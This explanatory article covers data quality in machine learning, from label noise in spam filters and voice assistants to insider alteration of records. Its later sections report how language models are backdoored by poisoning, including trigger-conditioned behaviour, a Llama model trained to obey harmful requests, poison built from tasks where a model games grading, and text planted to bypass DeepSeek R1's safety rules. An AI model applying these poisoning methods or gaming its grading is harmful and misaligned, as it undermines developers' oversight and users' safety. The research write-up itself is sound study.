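# Data quality in machine learning: insider alteration, ageing devices and defences at data collection

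## How predictive services learn from collected data

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing the rule out. Engineers use it when nobody can state the rule. For example, spammers change their wording faster than anyone could update a list of forbidden phrases, and no programmer could describe every way people pronounce "weather". The learned rule's output is called a prediction, even when it isn't about the future. A spam filter predicts that a message is spam, and a voice assistant predicts which words someone just spoke. Products that run a learned rule on new inputs are called predictive services.

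Faults in the examples can end up in the rule learned from them. Data quality means how accurate, complete, consistent and representative the data is for the task. People make honest errors, as when a tired worker clicks the wrong button. People also alter data on purpose, sometimes as insiders with authorised access to it. Security researchers call this data poisoning when the aim is to change what a system learns. Devices also age. A microphone changes physically over the years, so the same voice produces a different signal. Some of the resulting errors are random, while others are systematic, meaning that they lean in one direction, whether or not anyone intended it. *Machine Learning Systems in the IoT* (Toussaint and Ding, 2020), a paper about networked devices, compares data errors in a learning system to bugs in code.

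### Models, labels and mistakes

The learned rule is called a model. It consists of numbers, called parameters, and a structure that combines them to turn an input into an output. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* uses "label" for the answer attached to an example, such as "spam" or "not spam" (also called "ham") for an email, or the transcript for a recording. Some labels come from annotators, people whose job is to supply them, and many come from ordinary users.

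The examples a model learns from make up its training set. During training, the computer repeatedly predicts an answer for each example, measures how far the prediction is from the label, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference. This procedure does not check whether the labels are correct, so a wrong label pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

Builders keep some labelled examples out of training and use them as a test set, because a model can match its training examples closely and still fail on new ones. *A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats a record that appears in both sets as a defect, because the model has already seen the answer. Test sets also usually come from the same data sources as the training set, so if an annotator mislabelled both in the same way, the model's repetition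 of the mistake counts as a correct answer.

A spam filter makes a false positive when it marks a legitimate message as spam, and a false negative when it lets spam through. Suppose a filter handles 600 legitimate messages and 400 spam messages, marks 6 of the legitimate ones as spam and misses 20 of the spam messages. Its false positive rate is 6/600, or 1%, and its false negative rate is 20/400, or 5%. The overall accuracy of 97.4% does not show this difference, which matters to anyone who would rather delete twenty adverts than lose one job offer. Many filters give each message a score between 0 and 1, and engineers choose the threshold above which a message counts as spam. Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

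### The path of an email

When an email offering cheap printer ink reaches a Gmail user, the mail system records its text and various facts about its origin. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, lists some of the signals that the filters use: characteristics of the sending machine's network address, the sender's domain, whether bulk senders have authenticated themselves, and what users do with the mail. Bad data can enter at this stage because the sender composes much of this material. For example, Google's *Report spam in Gmail* warns of addresses that imitate a known sender by replacing the letter "O" with a zero.

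The model scores the message, which then lands in the inbox. The user clicks "Report spam" and in effect supplies a label for the message. The click moves the message to the spam folder and sends Google a copy, which the company may analyse.

Labels are the second place where bad data gets in. People can report a message as spam by mistake, and Gmail offers a "Not spam" button to undo this. They may also report newsletters they once signed up for, although Google suggests unsubscribing from those. Such a report accurately records annoyance but is unreliable evidence that the message is spam. Google uses the term "proxy label" for data that stands in for an answer nobody recorded directly. Its example is using photographs of people with umbrellas to tell whether it is raining, which produces wrong labels wherever people carry umbrellas against the sun.

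*Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) describes a language model that Google trained on phishing, malware and spam, and that reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before. The model adds a check on user reports, but it also learned from collected examples and can reproduce their errors.

Before training, engineers gather messages and labels into one dataset, clean it and convert it into a form the computer can use. A programming error at this stage can drop a field or attach labels to the wrong messages, and Toussaint and Ding note that data-processing errors spread through everything that follows. Training on the finished dataset produces an updated filter, which should send the next ink offer to spam.

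### The path of a spoken command

Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018) traces a request for the weather in Menlo Park through Alexa, the company's voice assistant, starting at the user's Echo speaker. The speaker keeps a moment of sound in temporary memory, continuously overwriting it, while software checks for the wake word "Alexa". When the software detects the word, the speaker starts streaming audio to Amazon's servers, including a fraction of a second from before the wake word.

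Anything that distorts sound, such as distance, a television or a worn microphone, can spoil the data at this point. The device processes the audio to emphasise speech from the user's direction and suppress other sound. The servers then check for the wake word again, using heavier computation than the speaker can perform, and stop processing if they cannot confirm it. A false positive results in an unintended recording, while a false negative leaves the user repeating "Alexa" to an unresponsive speaker.

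Speech recognition turns the audio into several candidate transcripts, each with a confidence score. One candidate in Amazon's illustration is "watt is the whether in men lo park". A second system takes the transcript with the highest score and works out that the user wants a forecast and for which place. A program called a skill fetches the forecast, and a synthetic voice reads it out. An error in the forecast would make the answer wrong but would not affect the speech model.

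Amazon stored the candidate transcripts and their scores to improve speech recognition, and also stored the system's interpretation of the request for machine learning. Amazon's privacy page, *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, which also covers the newer Alexa+, describes broadly the same process and explains the role of human labels. Reviewers examine what Amazon calls an "extremely small sample" of interactions and might find, for example, that Alexa mistook a question about the weather in Austin for one about Boston. Users can also flag a poor answer with a thumbs-down.

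Human reviewers also mishear recordings, and two of them may transcribe the same phrase differently. The size of the sample they review probably matters more. If they check only a small fraction of the recordings, no one checks most of the machine-made transcripts, and the value of those transcripts as training data depends on how developers select and use them.

### Bad data at training and bad data at prediction

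NIST (2025), the US standards agency, divides the life of a predictive model into training and deployment, when the model makes predictions on new data. Poisoning attacks target the training stage by changing the training data, which can change the model, while evasion attacks target the deployment stage by altering an input so that the trained model makes a wrong prediction.

Accidental faults can also lie in either the input or the model. If a hairdryer running beside an Echo causes "Austin" to be transcribed as "Boston", the model is sound, and the next request will work once the hairdryer is off. If annotators typed "Boston" for thousands of recordings of "Austin", a model that learns from those transcripts may repeat the mistake for every user, including people with perfect microphones in silent rooms. The user gets the wrong city in both cases. An engineer can often tell the two faults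 apart by playing the system a clean recording with a known transcript. A correct result points to the input, while a repeated error suggests a fault in the model.

Training faults also last longer. Toussaint and Ding point out that a model may make thousands or even millions of predictions before anyone retrains it. Deleting the faulty records does not repair the model, because their influence remains in its parameters. Amazon says, in another context, that when users delete their data, it may continue to use systems it trained on that data. To remove a bad label's effect, a builder generally has to correct the label and train the model again.

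Developers retrain predictive services because spammers change tactics and people ask for songs that did not exist last year. Toussaint and Ding (2020), in *Machine Learning Systems for Intelligent Services in the Internet of Things*, distinguish explicit retraining on new data from online learning, in which the model updates itself from a continuous stream. In both cases, the inputs used for prediction later become training examples, so a fault at prediction can carry over into training.

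A spammer could get an ink offer past an email filter by misspelling a few words. If the user ignores the message and engineers later label all delivered mail that drew no complaint as ham (legitimate mail), the offer enters the training set with the wrong label, and the next model learns to let similar messages through. Similarly, a muffled microphone could cause a voice service to transcribe "Austin" as "Boston". If the user gives up without correcting the transcript, the error becomes the label for that recording. Google's term for this general pattern is a feedback loop: what a model predicts today affects the examples that it, or a different model, learns from later.

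How much damage this does depends on how builders interpret the absence of a correction. Users can easily see spam in the inbox, but someone who never opens the spam folder won't find a genuine invoice there and click "Not spam", and Gmail deletes messages marked as spam after 30 days. False positives may therefore leave fewer corrections behind than false negatives do. Cutting off user feedback would still be a poor remedy, because it would also remove the corrections users do make. Kumaran credits machine learning that draws on user feedback with helping Gmail to adapt quickly to new spam.

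### What makes data good

Zhou and colleagues define data quality as fitness for purpose, so no dataset is good or bad in itself. For example, a recording full of kitchen noise is useless for an audiobook but valuable for training a smart speaker that will be used in a kitchen.

Belgoumri, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024), in *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning*, put the idea mathematically. What a builder wants is a low average error over all the inputs that the service will meet, which statisticians call the true risk. Nobody can calculate it, because nobody has all those inputs. Training therefore minimises the average error over the *n* examples collected:

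R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and the loss ℓ is a penalty for the gap between prediction and label. With enough independent examples that follow the same pattern as real use, a low R̂ is a good sign that the true risk is also low. The examples may not follow that pattern if they include too many of some kinds of case and too few of others, which is a failure of representativeness, or if their labels are wrong, which is a failure of accuracy.

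Completeness and consistency make up the rest of the usual list.

| Dimension | Meaning | Fault in a spam filter's data | Fault in a voice assistant's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Records and labels match the facts | A bank's genuine statement carries the label "spam" | The transcript reads "Boston" where the speaker said "Austin" |
| Completeness | Few values are missing | Some messages have lost the sender's domain | Recordings begin late and lack the first syllable |
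| Consistency | The same format and conventions apply throughout | One team labels newsletters "spam", another "ham" | One annotator writes "7 pm", another "seven in the evening" |
| Representativeness | The data covers the range of cases in real use | Every message comes from one English-speaking company | Every speaker is an adult in a quiet room |

Zhou and colleagues call accuracy "correctness" and representativeness "comprehensiveness", and they caution that the dimensions overlap. For instance, a gap in a record can make it inaccurate as well as incomplete.

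Data can be intact and still be false. A record is intact if nothing has changed it since its creation, and software can test for that by comparing the file with a digital fingerprint taken earlier. This test does not check whether the record was true to begin with. When a hacker sends spam from a friend's account, the address is real and the message arrives unaltered, but the friend did not write it. Similarly, a recording from a worn microphone can be intact even though the microphone distorted the sound. Google raises the same doubt about labels from instruments such as barometers, asking how anyone can be sure that they are all calibrated the same way.

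Accurate data can also mislead if it covers the wrong cases. Suppose every transcript in a collection is correct, but almost none come from people with a Glaswegian accent. If Glaswegians give 2% of the commands, an assistant could misunderstand every one of them and still score 98% overall. Belgoumri and colleagues make the general point that a model with nearly the best possible average can have an arbitrarily high error on a small enough group. Amazon says it trains on real interactions from a diverse range of customers because their dialects, vocabularies and rooms differ. Checking transcripts one at a time would never expose the gap, because each one is correct, so the builder has to compare the whole collection with the people who will use the service.

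## How errors in data become errors in predictions

Some faults in training data ruin a model, while others barely affect it. Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) compared such faults in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance* by damaging nine datasets in small steps and recording how far performance fell. But they spread the damage at random, which someone altering data on purpose would have no reason to do. The firmest results on deliberate damage come from a branch of mathematics that dates from the 1980s and sets limits on what any learning method can recover from corrupted examples.

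### Spoiling good data on purpose

Budach and colleagues ran fifteen algorithms on tables of the kind that businesses keep, such as 1,000 loans from a German bank and 15,157 listings for used Volkswagens. Five algorithms sorted records into classes, as a spam filter does, five predicted a number such as a price, and five grouped similar records without using labels. The classification algorithms included a small neural network, a model made of layers of simple connected units.

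For each of six kinds of fault, the researchers wrote a program that introduced it in controlled amounts, in most cases from none to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They put the fault into the training data, the test data or both. They scored classification with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that falls both when a filter marks ham as spam and when it misses spam. Their overall ratings of the damage were:

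| Fault | Sorting into classes | Predicting a number | Grouping without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | High | High | High |
| Wrong values in the inputs | High | High | High |
| Wrong labels | High | High | Low |
| Very unequal class sizes | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Exact duplicates | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Several names for one thing ("New York", "NYC") | Low | Low | Low |

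Even the faults rated "high" had limited effect until they were common. With up to 20% of the training labels wrong, most classification methods lost no more than about 10% in F1. Performance collapsed when the share of correct labels fell to one divided by the number of classes (half for a yes-or-no question). From that point on, every method did worse than guessing at random in the correct class proportions.

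Missing values did the most harm when they appeared only after training. Classifiers tolerated gaps in up to about 40% of the training values, but when only the test data had gaps, performance fell faster and ended below that of a model that always gives the most common answer. The researchers filled each gap with a placeholder, such as −1 for a person's age. A model trained without the placeholder treats it as a real age, but one trained on incomplete records can learn to give it little weight. Discarding every incomplete email before training may produce a filter that handles incomplete emails badly.

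Duplicates mattered only in small datasets. On the 1,000 loans, the neural network's score dropped as soon as a small amount of duplication was added, because the repeated records gained too much weight. This result is consistent with the warning by Zhou and colleagues about records that appear in both the training and test sets. Budach and colleagues separated the two sets before adding duplicates to each, so no record was copied from one set into the other.

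Wrong labels in the test set distort a model's measured performance without changing the model itself. Mislabelling 20% of the test examples made the classifiers look up to about 10% worse than they were. At 40%, a sound model for predicting which telephone customers would leave scored worse than the simplest baseline, which could lead a developer to discard a good model. Northcutt and colleagues, cited by Budach and colleagues, estimated that 3.3% of the labels in the test sets they examined were wrong, and found that even small increases in that share could change which model scored best.

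When the researchers corrupted the labels in both the training and test sets, scores fell at first and then rose again once most labels were wrong, because the model's repeated mistakes then matched the wrong labels in the test set.

The direction of the errors also mattered. On the used-car data, simple linear models kept almost all their accuracy even as the training prices became wildly wrong. The errors were as likely to be too high as too low, so they cancelled out and the fitted line stayed roughly where it was. If every price had been 10% too high, the line would have moved up too. A sensor that always reads two degrees warm would likewise shift a line fitted to its readings.

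These experiments used small tables and introduced one fault at a time, spread at random. Real faults are usually less tidy. Li and colleagues cleaned datasets instead and, according to Budach and colleagues, found similar results. Repairing missing values and wrong labels was likely to improve classifiers, while removing duplicates and inconsistencies tended to change little. The ranking therefore probably holds for ordinary tabular data, but applying it to speech recordings would require further tests.

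### Why random label errors mostly cost data

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced the random classification noise model in 1988. Under this model, each label in a spam filter's training set, for example, has the same chance of being wrong, whatever the message. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, shows why a learner can learn despite such noise.

Call the share of flipped labels η, and let R be the true error of some candidate rule, meaning the share of real messages it gets wrong. The rule can disagree with a training label in two ways. Either the label is right and the rule is wrong, which happens in (1 − η) × R of cases, or the label is wrong and the rule is right, which happens in η × (1 − R) of cases. Adding the two gives

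disagreement = η + R × (1 − 2η)

As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped (η < 1/2), a rule with a lower true error is expected to disagree with fewer of them. With 20% of labels flipped, a rule that is wrong 5% of the time disagrees with 23% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with 26%. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will therefore find a good one if it has enough examples.

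However, the gap between the two rules has shrunk from five percentage points to three. In general, it shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η, where η is the fraction of labels that are wrong. Chance fluctuations fall only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many examples. The data needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)². This is 1.56 times as much data as clean labels would require when 10% of labels are wrong, 2.78 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. At 50%, no amount of data is enough, because the labels carry no information.

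The full version of the result gives a number of examples, m, that is certain to suffice:

m = 2 × ln(2N/δ) / (ε² × (1 − 2η)²)

N is the number of candidate rules, ε is the error the builder will tolerate, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With 1,000 candidate rules, a 5% error and a 5% chance of failure, the number of examples required is about 8,500 as the share of wrong labels, η, approaches zero, 23,500 when η is 20% and 212,000 when it is 40%. These are cautious upper limits, and Laird later proved a smaller one. The guarantee also assumes that one of the candidate rules is perfect, which nobody can be sure of when filtering spam.

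The formula accounts for much of what Budach and colleagues measured. Their two-class methods broke down at 50% wrong labels, where 1 − 2η reaches zero. The formula also helps explain the mild losses at 20%. With a fifth of the labels flipped, the telephone company's roughly 5,600 training records are about as useful as 2,000 clean ones, which may be plenty for a yes-or-no prediction. The disagreement formula also applies to a faulty test set. If a model is wrong 25% of the time and 20% of the test labels are flipped, its measured error is 35%, ten points too high.

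When label noise is random, a perfect rule disagrees with the labels only where the labels are wrong, so its disagreement rate estimates the noise rate η. Angluin and Laird used this to design a procedure for finding an upper limit on η. It tries 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, drawing a larger sample each time, and stops when some rule fits the data well enough to justify the limit. In practice, a builder whose best filter disagrees with 12% of the labels cannot tell from that number alone whether the labels or the filter is wrong.

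Annotators make more errors on some messages than on others, because some are harder to label. Theorists model this as Massart noise, in which the error rate varies from one input to another but stays below one half everywhere. Under this model, a perfect rule still has the fewest expected disagreements with the labels, because each kind of message gets the right label more often than the wrong one. If most labels for some kind of message are wrong, the learner disagrees with fewer of them by copying the mistake.

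### The error floor under deliberate corruption

In the malicious noise model, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985, an adversary controls a randomly chosen share η of the training examples and can replace both the input and the label with anything. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that a learner that outputs one fixed rule cannot guarantee an error rate below about η/(1 − η), even with unlimited data. When η is 5%, that limit is about 5.3%.

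The argument needs only two rules and two inputs. In a hypothetical example, a spam filter receives only a shop's receipts and a newsletter. Receipts make up 18 of every 19 messages, and the newsletter makes up the rest, about 5.3%. Both rules label the receipts ham, but one labels the newsletter ham and the other labels it spam. One of the rules is true, and the learner has to work out which from 2,000 examples.

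The adversary controls a random 5% of the 2,000 training examples, or 100. The other 1,900 are unaltered and contain, on average, 1,800 receipts and 100 correctly labelled newsletters. The adversary replaces all 100 of the examples they control with mislabelled newsletters. The training set now contains 1,800 receipts, 100 newsletters marked ham and 100 newsletters marked spam.

The same trick would have produced the same collection if the other rule had been the true one. Even two million examples would show the same proportions in both situations, so the learner cannot distinguish them from the data. It must give one answer for the newsletter, and either answer would be wrong on 5.3% of real mail in one of the two situations.

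The general formula comes from making the two piles equal. If newsletters make up a share ε of real mail, the honest ones are (1 − η) × ε of the training set and the false ones are η, so the piles are equal when ε = η/(1 − η). An adversary who controls more examples than this requires can keep the piles equal by submitting the surplus honestly. For fixed rules, the lower bound on error cannot be much higher than η/(1 − η), because a learner that simply minimises disagreements with the training set gets its error almost that low.

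Diochnos also presents a result by Robert Sloan about an adversary who may choose only the labels, and only on examples picked by chance. This adversary does no more harm than random flipping, and the same number of examples suffices, so bad intent alone does not explain the difference from random noise. Each time the adversary leaves alone a label that random noise would have flipped, the true rule agrees with one more example, and no bad rule can gain more than one agreement. The adversary in the newsletter example did damage by using the same message for every false example.

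An adversary who can choose which examples to corrupt does not need to rewrite them. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which the adversary sees the whole dataset before making that choice. The error floor for a fixed rule is then 2η, where η is the fraction of the data the adversary controls, so control of 5% gives a floor of 10%. Suppose the newsletter makes up 10% of the mail, or 200 of the 2,000 examples. Relabelling 100 of them produces the same even split without changing the text of any message.

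This attack also works when there are many different inputs. Diochnos describes rules that depend only on how many of an input's yes-or-no features are "yes", so all inputs with the same count form a group and get the same answer. The learner in effect takes a majority vote within each group, so an attacker needs to relabel only slightly more than half the examples in each group they target. With a large enough sample, changing slightly more than 2.5% of the labels can force an error of at least 5%.

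A learner can guarantee a lower error by randomizing some of its predictions. If the filter tosses a coin each time the newsletter arrives, it is wrong about the newsletter half the time whichever rule is true, and its error on all mail drops from 5.3% to 2.6%. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 1999 that no learner can guarantee less than half the lowest error a fixed rule can guarantee, but with a realistic amount of data their own method reached only six-sevenths of the fixed-rule error. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives a method that gets arbitrarily close to half. The data it needs grows in proportion to the richness of the set of candidate rules.

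Randomising the rule helps less against an adversary who picks the examples. Blanc proves that the best possible guarantee for a randomised rule is then 1.5η, or 7.5% at η = 5%, compared with 10% for a fixed rule. The guarantee improves to 5% if the learner also knows how real inputs are distributed, which it can estimate from a large sample of unlabelled messages that nobody has tampered with.

A randomised filter could deliver a newsletter on Monday and hide the same one on Tuesday, which nobody would want. However, a randomised rule is equivalent to one that outputs probabilities, and many filters already give each message a score. Blanc also points out that the higher minimum error for fixed rules depends on a single input that recurs often, such as the newsletter. If no input is very common, a builder can convert the randomised rule into a fixed one with nearly the same error. For a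 message that does recur often, it is sensible to have someone determine the correct label once and store it.

All these floors are worst cases. To reach them, the adversary has to know roughly what the learner is choosing between, and the mail has to contain a suitable target. A real filter with a 5% corruption rate will not necessarily have a 5.3% error, but collecting more data from the same corrupted supply cannot rule that error out.

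### Does enough clean data drown the bad?

Adding clean data reduces the harm from random label errors. By the 1/(1 − 2η)² rule, 10,000 examples with 40% of their labels flipped are about as useful as 400 clean ones. Adding 10,000 clean examples lowers the share of wrong labels to 20%, and the combined 20,000 are about as useful as 7,200 clean ones.

That is a large gain, but training on the 10,000 clean examples alone worked better. Noise harms a learner that treats every example alike, so when a builder knows which batch is bad, leaving it out can be more effective than diluting it with more data.

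In experiments by Budach and colleagues, neural networks were neither unusually resistant nor unusually vulnerable to random label errors. Their network withstood wrong training values best when it predicted house and car prices. When it classified loans and telephone customers, its results under wrong labels varied widely between runs.

Some deliberate attacks have also failed because the bad data was diluted. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which Rando and Tramèr tried to plant a backdoor in chatbots by corrupting the human preference ratings that developers use to train them. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. When less than about 5% of the ratings were bad, the attack failed to produce a backdoor that worked across requests.

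Results like these encouraged people to describe attacks by the percentage of data an attacker controls. This makes attacks on large models seem difficult, because even 0.1% of their training text is an enormous amount to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, as is normal practice, so the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

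The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began with a snippet of ordinary writing, followed by the trigger and then random gibberish. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense. To detect the nonsense, they used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger was enough to indicate visibly degraded writing.

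The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest's, yet the backdoor was about equally strong in both. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. They taught a version of Meta's Llama to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

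The order of training did matter somewhat. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, thousands of further training steps on clean text alone slowly weakened the backdoor. How fast it faded depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data, and they could not explain why. They also did not test whether a backdoor from early training survives the safety training that commercial chatbots go through, so the figure of 250 may not apply to those chatbots.

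Billions of clean sentences fail to cancel the effect of 250 poisoned documents, probably because they never contradict them. A correctly labelled newsletter is evidence against a wrongly labelled one, but an ordinary sentence without the trigger is no evidence about what should follow the trigger, so the model can fit both the clean and the poisoned text perfectly. The backdoor also stays within the error limits of the previous section, because those limits concern the average error on real inputs, and an input that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to the average. For the same reason, an ordinary test set does not reveal the backdoor.

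Clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. Clarke and colleagues' simplest demonstration uses a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. They took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, put a white patch in the bottom right corner of each and labelled them all "7". They then trained the network on these together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. As expected, the patch made the network misread almost every 0 to 4, but the network read only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as "7".

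Next, the researchers added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 with no patch in that corner. The share of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s that the network classified as "7" rose to 60.5%, compared with at most 0.3% when the patch was absent. When they instead added the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the rate fell to 6.2%, so the quantity of clean data alone did not cause the rise.

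In the poisoned set, every digit from 0 to 4 has a patch and the label "7", so the network can learn to predict the label from the digit's shape and largely ignore the patch. The clean images prevent this because they show the same shapes with other labels. The network then has to use the patch to predict "7" for these digits, and a patch can appear on any digit.

Language models behaved similarly. Clarke and colleagues told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can still pick up another model's habits from such data if both started as the same model. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the 5,000 lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists to the training data that the unmodified model had written for other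 users, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training for longer on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

The researchers sum up the mechanism in a simple statistical model. It predicts the share L of the habit that carries over to ordinary conversation with the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to change, and the researchers set them at 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at about 3%. The formula matches the German experiment only roughly, and it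 cannot explain why a very large number of poisoned examples sometimes works on its own, as 50,000 did for another model.

Further experiments mostly supported the role of resemblance. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero. In another test, the poison consisted of tasks in which a model gamed the grading under a prompt that asked it to. Clean data that closely matched the poison raised the rate of harmful answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%. General instructions raised it to 9.7%, and with mathematics problems it was 6.0%.

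Clarke and colleagues found that too much clean data can reverse the effect. The poison weakened again once the average training batch, the handful of examples a model processes at once, held less than one poisoned example. They used small models and poison they had built themselves, so how often the effect occurs by accident is unknown. Their results still undermine the precaution of training a trial model on suspicious data alone, because a builder may see nothing wrong and then create the backdoor by merging that data with good data.

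People disagree about whether adding clean data dilutes errors because they have different errors in mind. Random label errors are scattered over messages that also appear with correct labels, so more clean data outweighs them. It doesn't outweigh a backdoor, because a backdoor ties a wrong answer to a signal that clean data lacks.

Many systematic errors fall between these cases. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 newsletters and a confused annotator has marked 600 of them as spam. Adding a million receipts and personal letters makes the errors a tiny fraction of the dataset, but 60% of the newsletters are still mislabelled, and a filter that can recognise newsletters will probably still mark them as spam. Adding 500 correctly labelled newsletters would give 900 correct labels against 600 wrong ones, but the builder would have to know that newsletters are the problem, just as correcting a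 backdoor this way would require knowing the trigger.

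## Data alteration by insiders

Insider alteration occurs when someone with authorised access to data, or to the means of collecting it, knowingly enters, changes or deletes records or labels so that the data doesn't match what it should record. The person need not know that a model will be trained on the data. A water company inspector who invents a pressure reading to get home early has altered data, even if the company only decides years later to train a model to predict burst pipes. Data poisoning, by contrast, is intended to change what a model learns, and outsiders can do it too.

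*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how, in 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users get past the model's safety rules. The researcher was an outsider and needed no access to DeepSeek's own systems.

Insider alteration differs from honest error only in what the person knew. An inspector who types 35 instead of 53 by mistake may produce the same record as one who lies, so nobody can tell which happened from the number alone. An accident is usually the better first guess. In *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems*, Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) interviewed people who build machine learning systems and traced most of the problems the interviewees reported to poor tools, organisational difficulties and gaps in knowledge.

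Stealing data harms its owner, but it does not make the data less accurate or worsen models trained on it, such as spam filters. For example, a jury found the former Google engineer Linwei Ding guilty of stealing the company's AI trade secrets, and although a federal judge overturned his espionage convictions in August 2026, the theft verdict stands, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026).

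Users gaming a service is a closer parallel to insider alteration. A spammer might open a hundred email accounts and click "Not spam" on their own adverts. The service records those clicks accurately but is wrong to treat them as honest opinions, whereas an employee who edits the stored clicks makes the record itself false. Banerjee and Aarne describe a tactic against chatbots similar to the spammer's, in which users coax out bad answers and then reward them with a thumbs-up.

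### Three hard cases

A field worker with a quota of thirty pressure readings a day visits twenty sites and makes up the other ten readings. This is insider alteration because the worker knows the ten readings are false, even though they have nothing against the model and may never have heard of it. The worker's motive affects the kind of damage done. Someone who wants to avoid questions will probably copy last week's values or choose numbers near the average, which hides the unusual pressures that are most important for a model for burst pipes.

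An annotator who pastes in a chatbot's answers may sincerely believe them, and many of the answers will be right. This still counts as data alteration if the builder asked for the annotator's own judgement, because the label doesn't record that judgement, but not if the instructions allow AI help.

The harm is easy to miss when several annotators paste answers from the same chatbot. Dataset builders often give the same item to three people and trust a unanimous answer. If each person independently gets a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time, all three will be wrong only 0.1% of the time. But if all three paste answers from a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, they can all be wrong on 10% of the items.

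The third case is a police commander who changes a burglary report to "lost property". Commanders have the authority to correct classifications, and if the owner has since found the missing laptop, the change makes the data better. If the commander believes that a burglar took it and wants a lower burglary figure, the change is insider alteration. The same commander could also rewrite the rules so that a break-in without a theft counts as vandalism from January. This falls outside the definition because every record follows the rules and nobody has falsified anything, but a model trained on data from before and after the change would still learn that burglary fell in January.

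### What each role can change

Suppose the water company trains its model on inspectors' readings and on photographs of pipes, which annotators mark as "cracked" or "sound". Inspectors, like anyone who records data, can falsify only what they collect themselves, but they do it before any other copy exists, so a digital fingerprint taken afterwards will match the false data. They know which entries the form rejects, such as a negative pressure, and they usually know whether anyone ever revisits a site. A plausible false reading shows no sign of falsification, so the evidence tends to come from related records, such as a phone's location history or ten "visits" logged within five minutes.

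Annotators control the labels but usually cannot edit the photographs. The harm they can do depends heavily on who chooses the photographs they label. If software gives one annotator a random 5% of the photographs, that person can mislabel only about 5% of the photographs of any common type of pipe, and correct labels from everyone else outweigh the false ones. According to Robert Sloan's result, this does no more harm than flipping labels at random. But an annotator who can pick tasks freely could take every photograph of one rare valve and mislabel them all.

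Many builders test annotators by hiding items with known answers among the ordinary ones. Annotators may know that such items exist without knowing which ones, though they can guess if the same item keeps appearing. Annotation software can store an account name with each label, so the builder can compare one person's work with that of others.

Data engineers write the programs that merge, filter and convert the data, so they can change every record at once. A single line of code that drops readings from pumps "under repair" could remove most of the evidence of bursts. Engineers also know the automatic checks well and have often written them. Their changes leave traces in the code's history and, if the company keeps the raw data, in differences between the raw and processed data. Finding the line doesn't settle who is to blame, because a malicious filter can look identical to a careless one.

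Administrators run the servers, accounts, backups and logs, so one might alter a reading and then delete the log entry for the change, leaving evidence only in copies that person doesn't control. Security engineers therefore divide these powers among several people and sign records. Banerjee and Aarne extend the concern to executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need.

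### False records in hospitals

Transplant medicine offers the easiest example of an altered record changing a prediction, because anyone can redo the arithmetic. Many European countries rank patients who need a liver by the MELD score, which, as *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver Disease (MELD) diagnostics* explains, predicts death within three months from three blood measurements. In its standard form the score is

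MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin builds up in the blood when the liver fails, and creatinine when the kidneys fail. Both are measured here in milligrams per decilitre. INR measures how slowly blood clots. Dialysis changes the creatinine level, so the rules set the creatinine value to 4.0 for anyone who has had at least two dialysis sessions in the past week.

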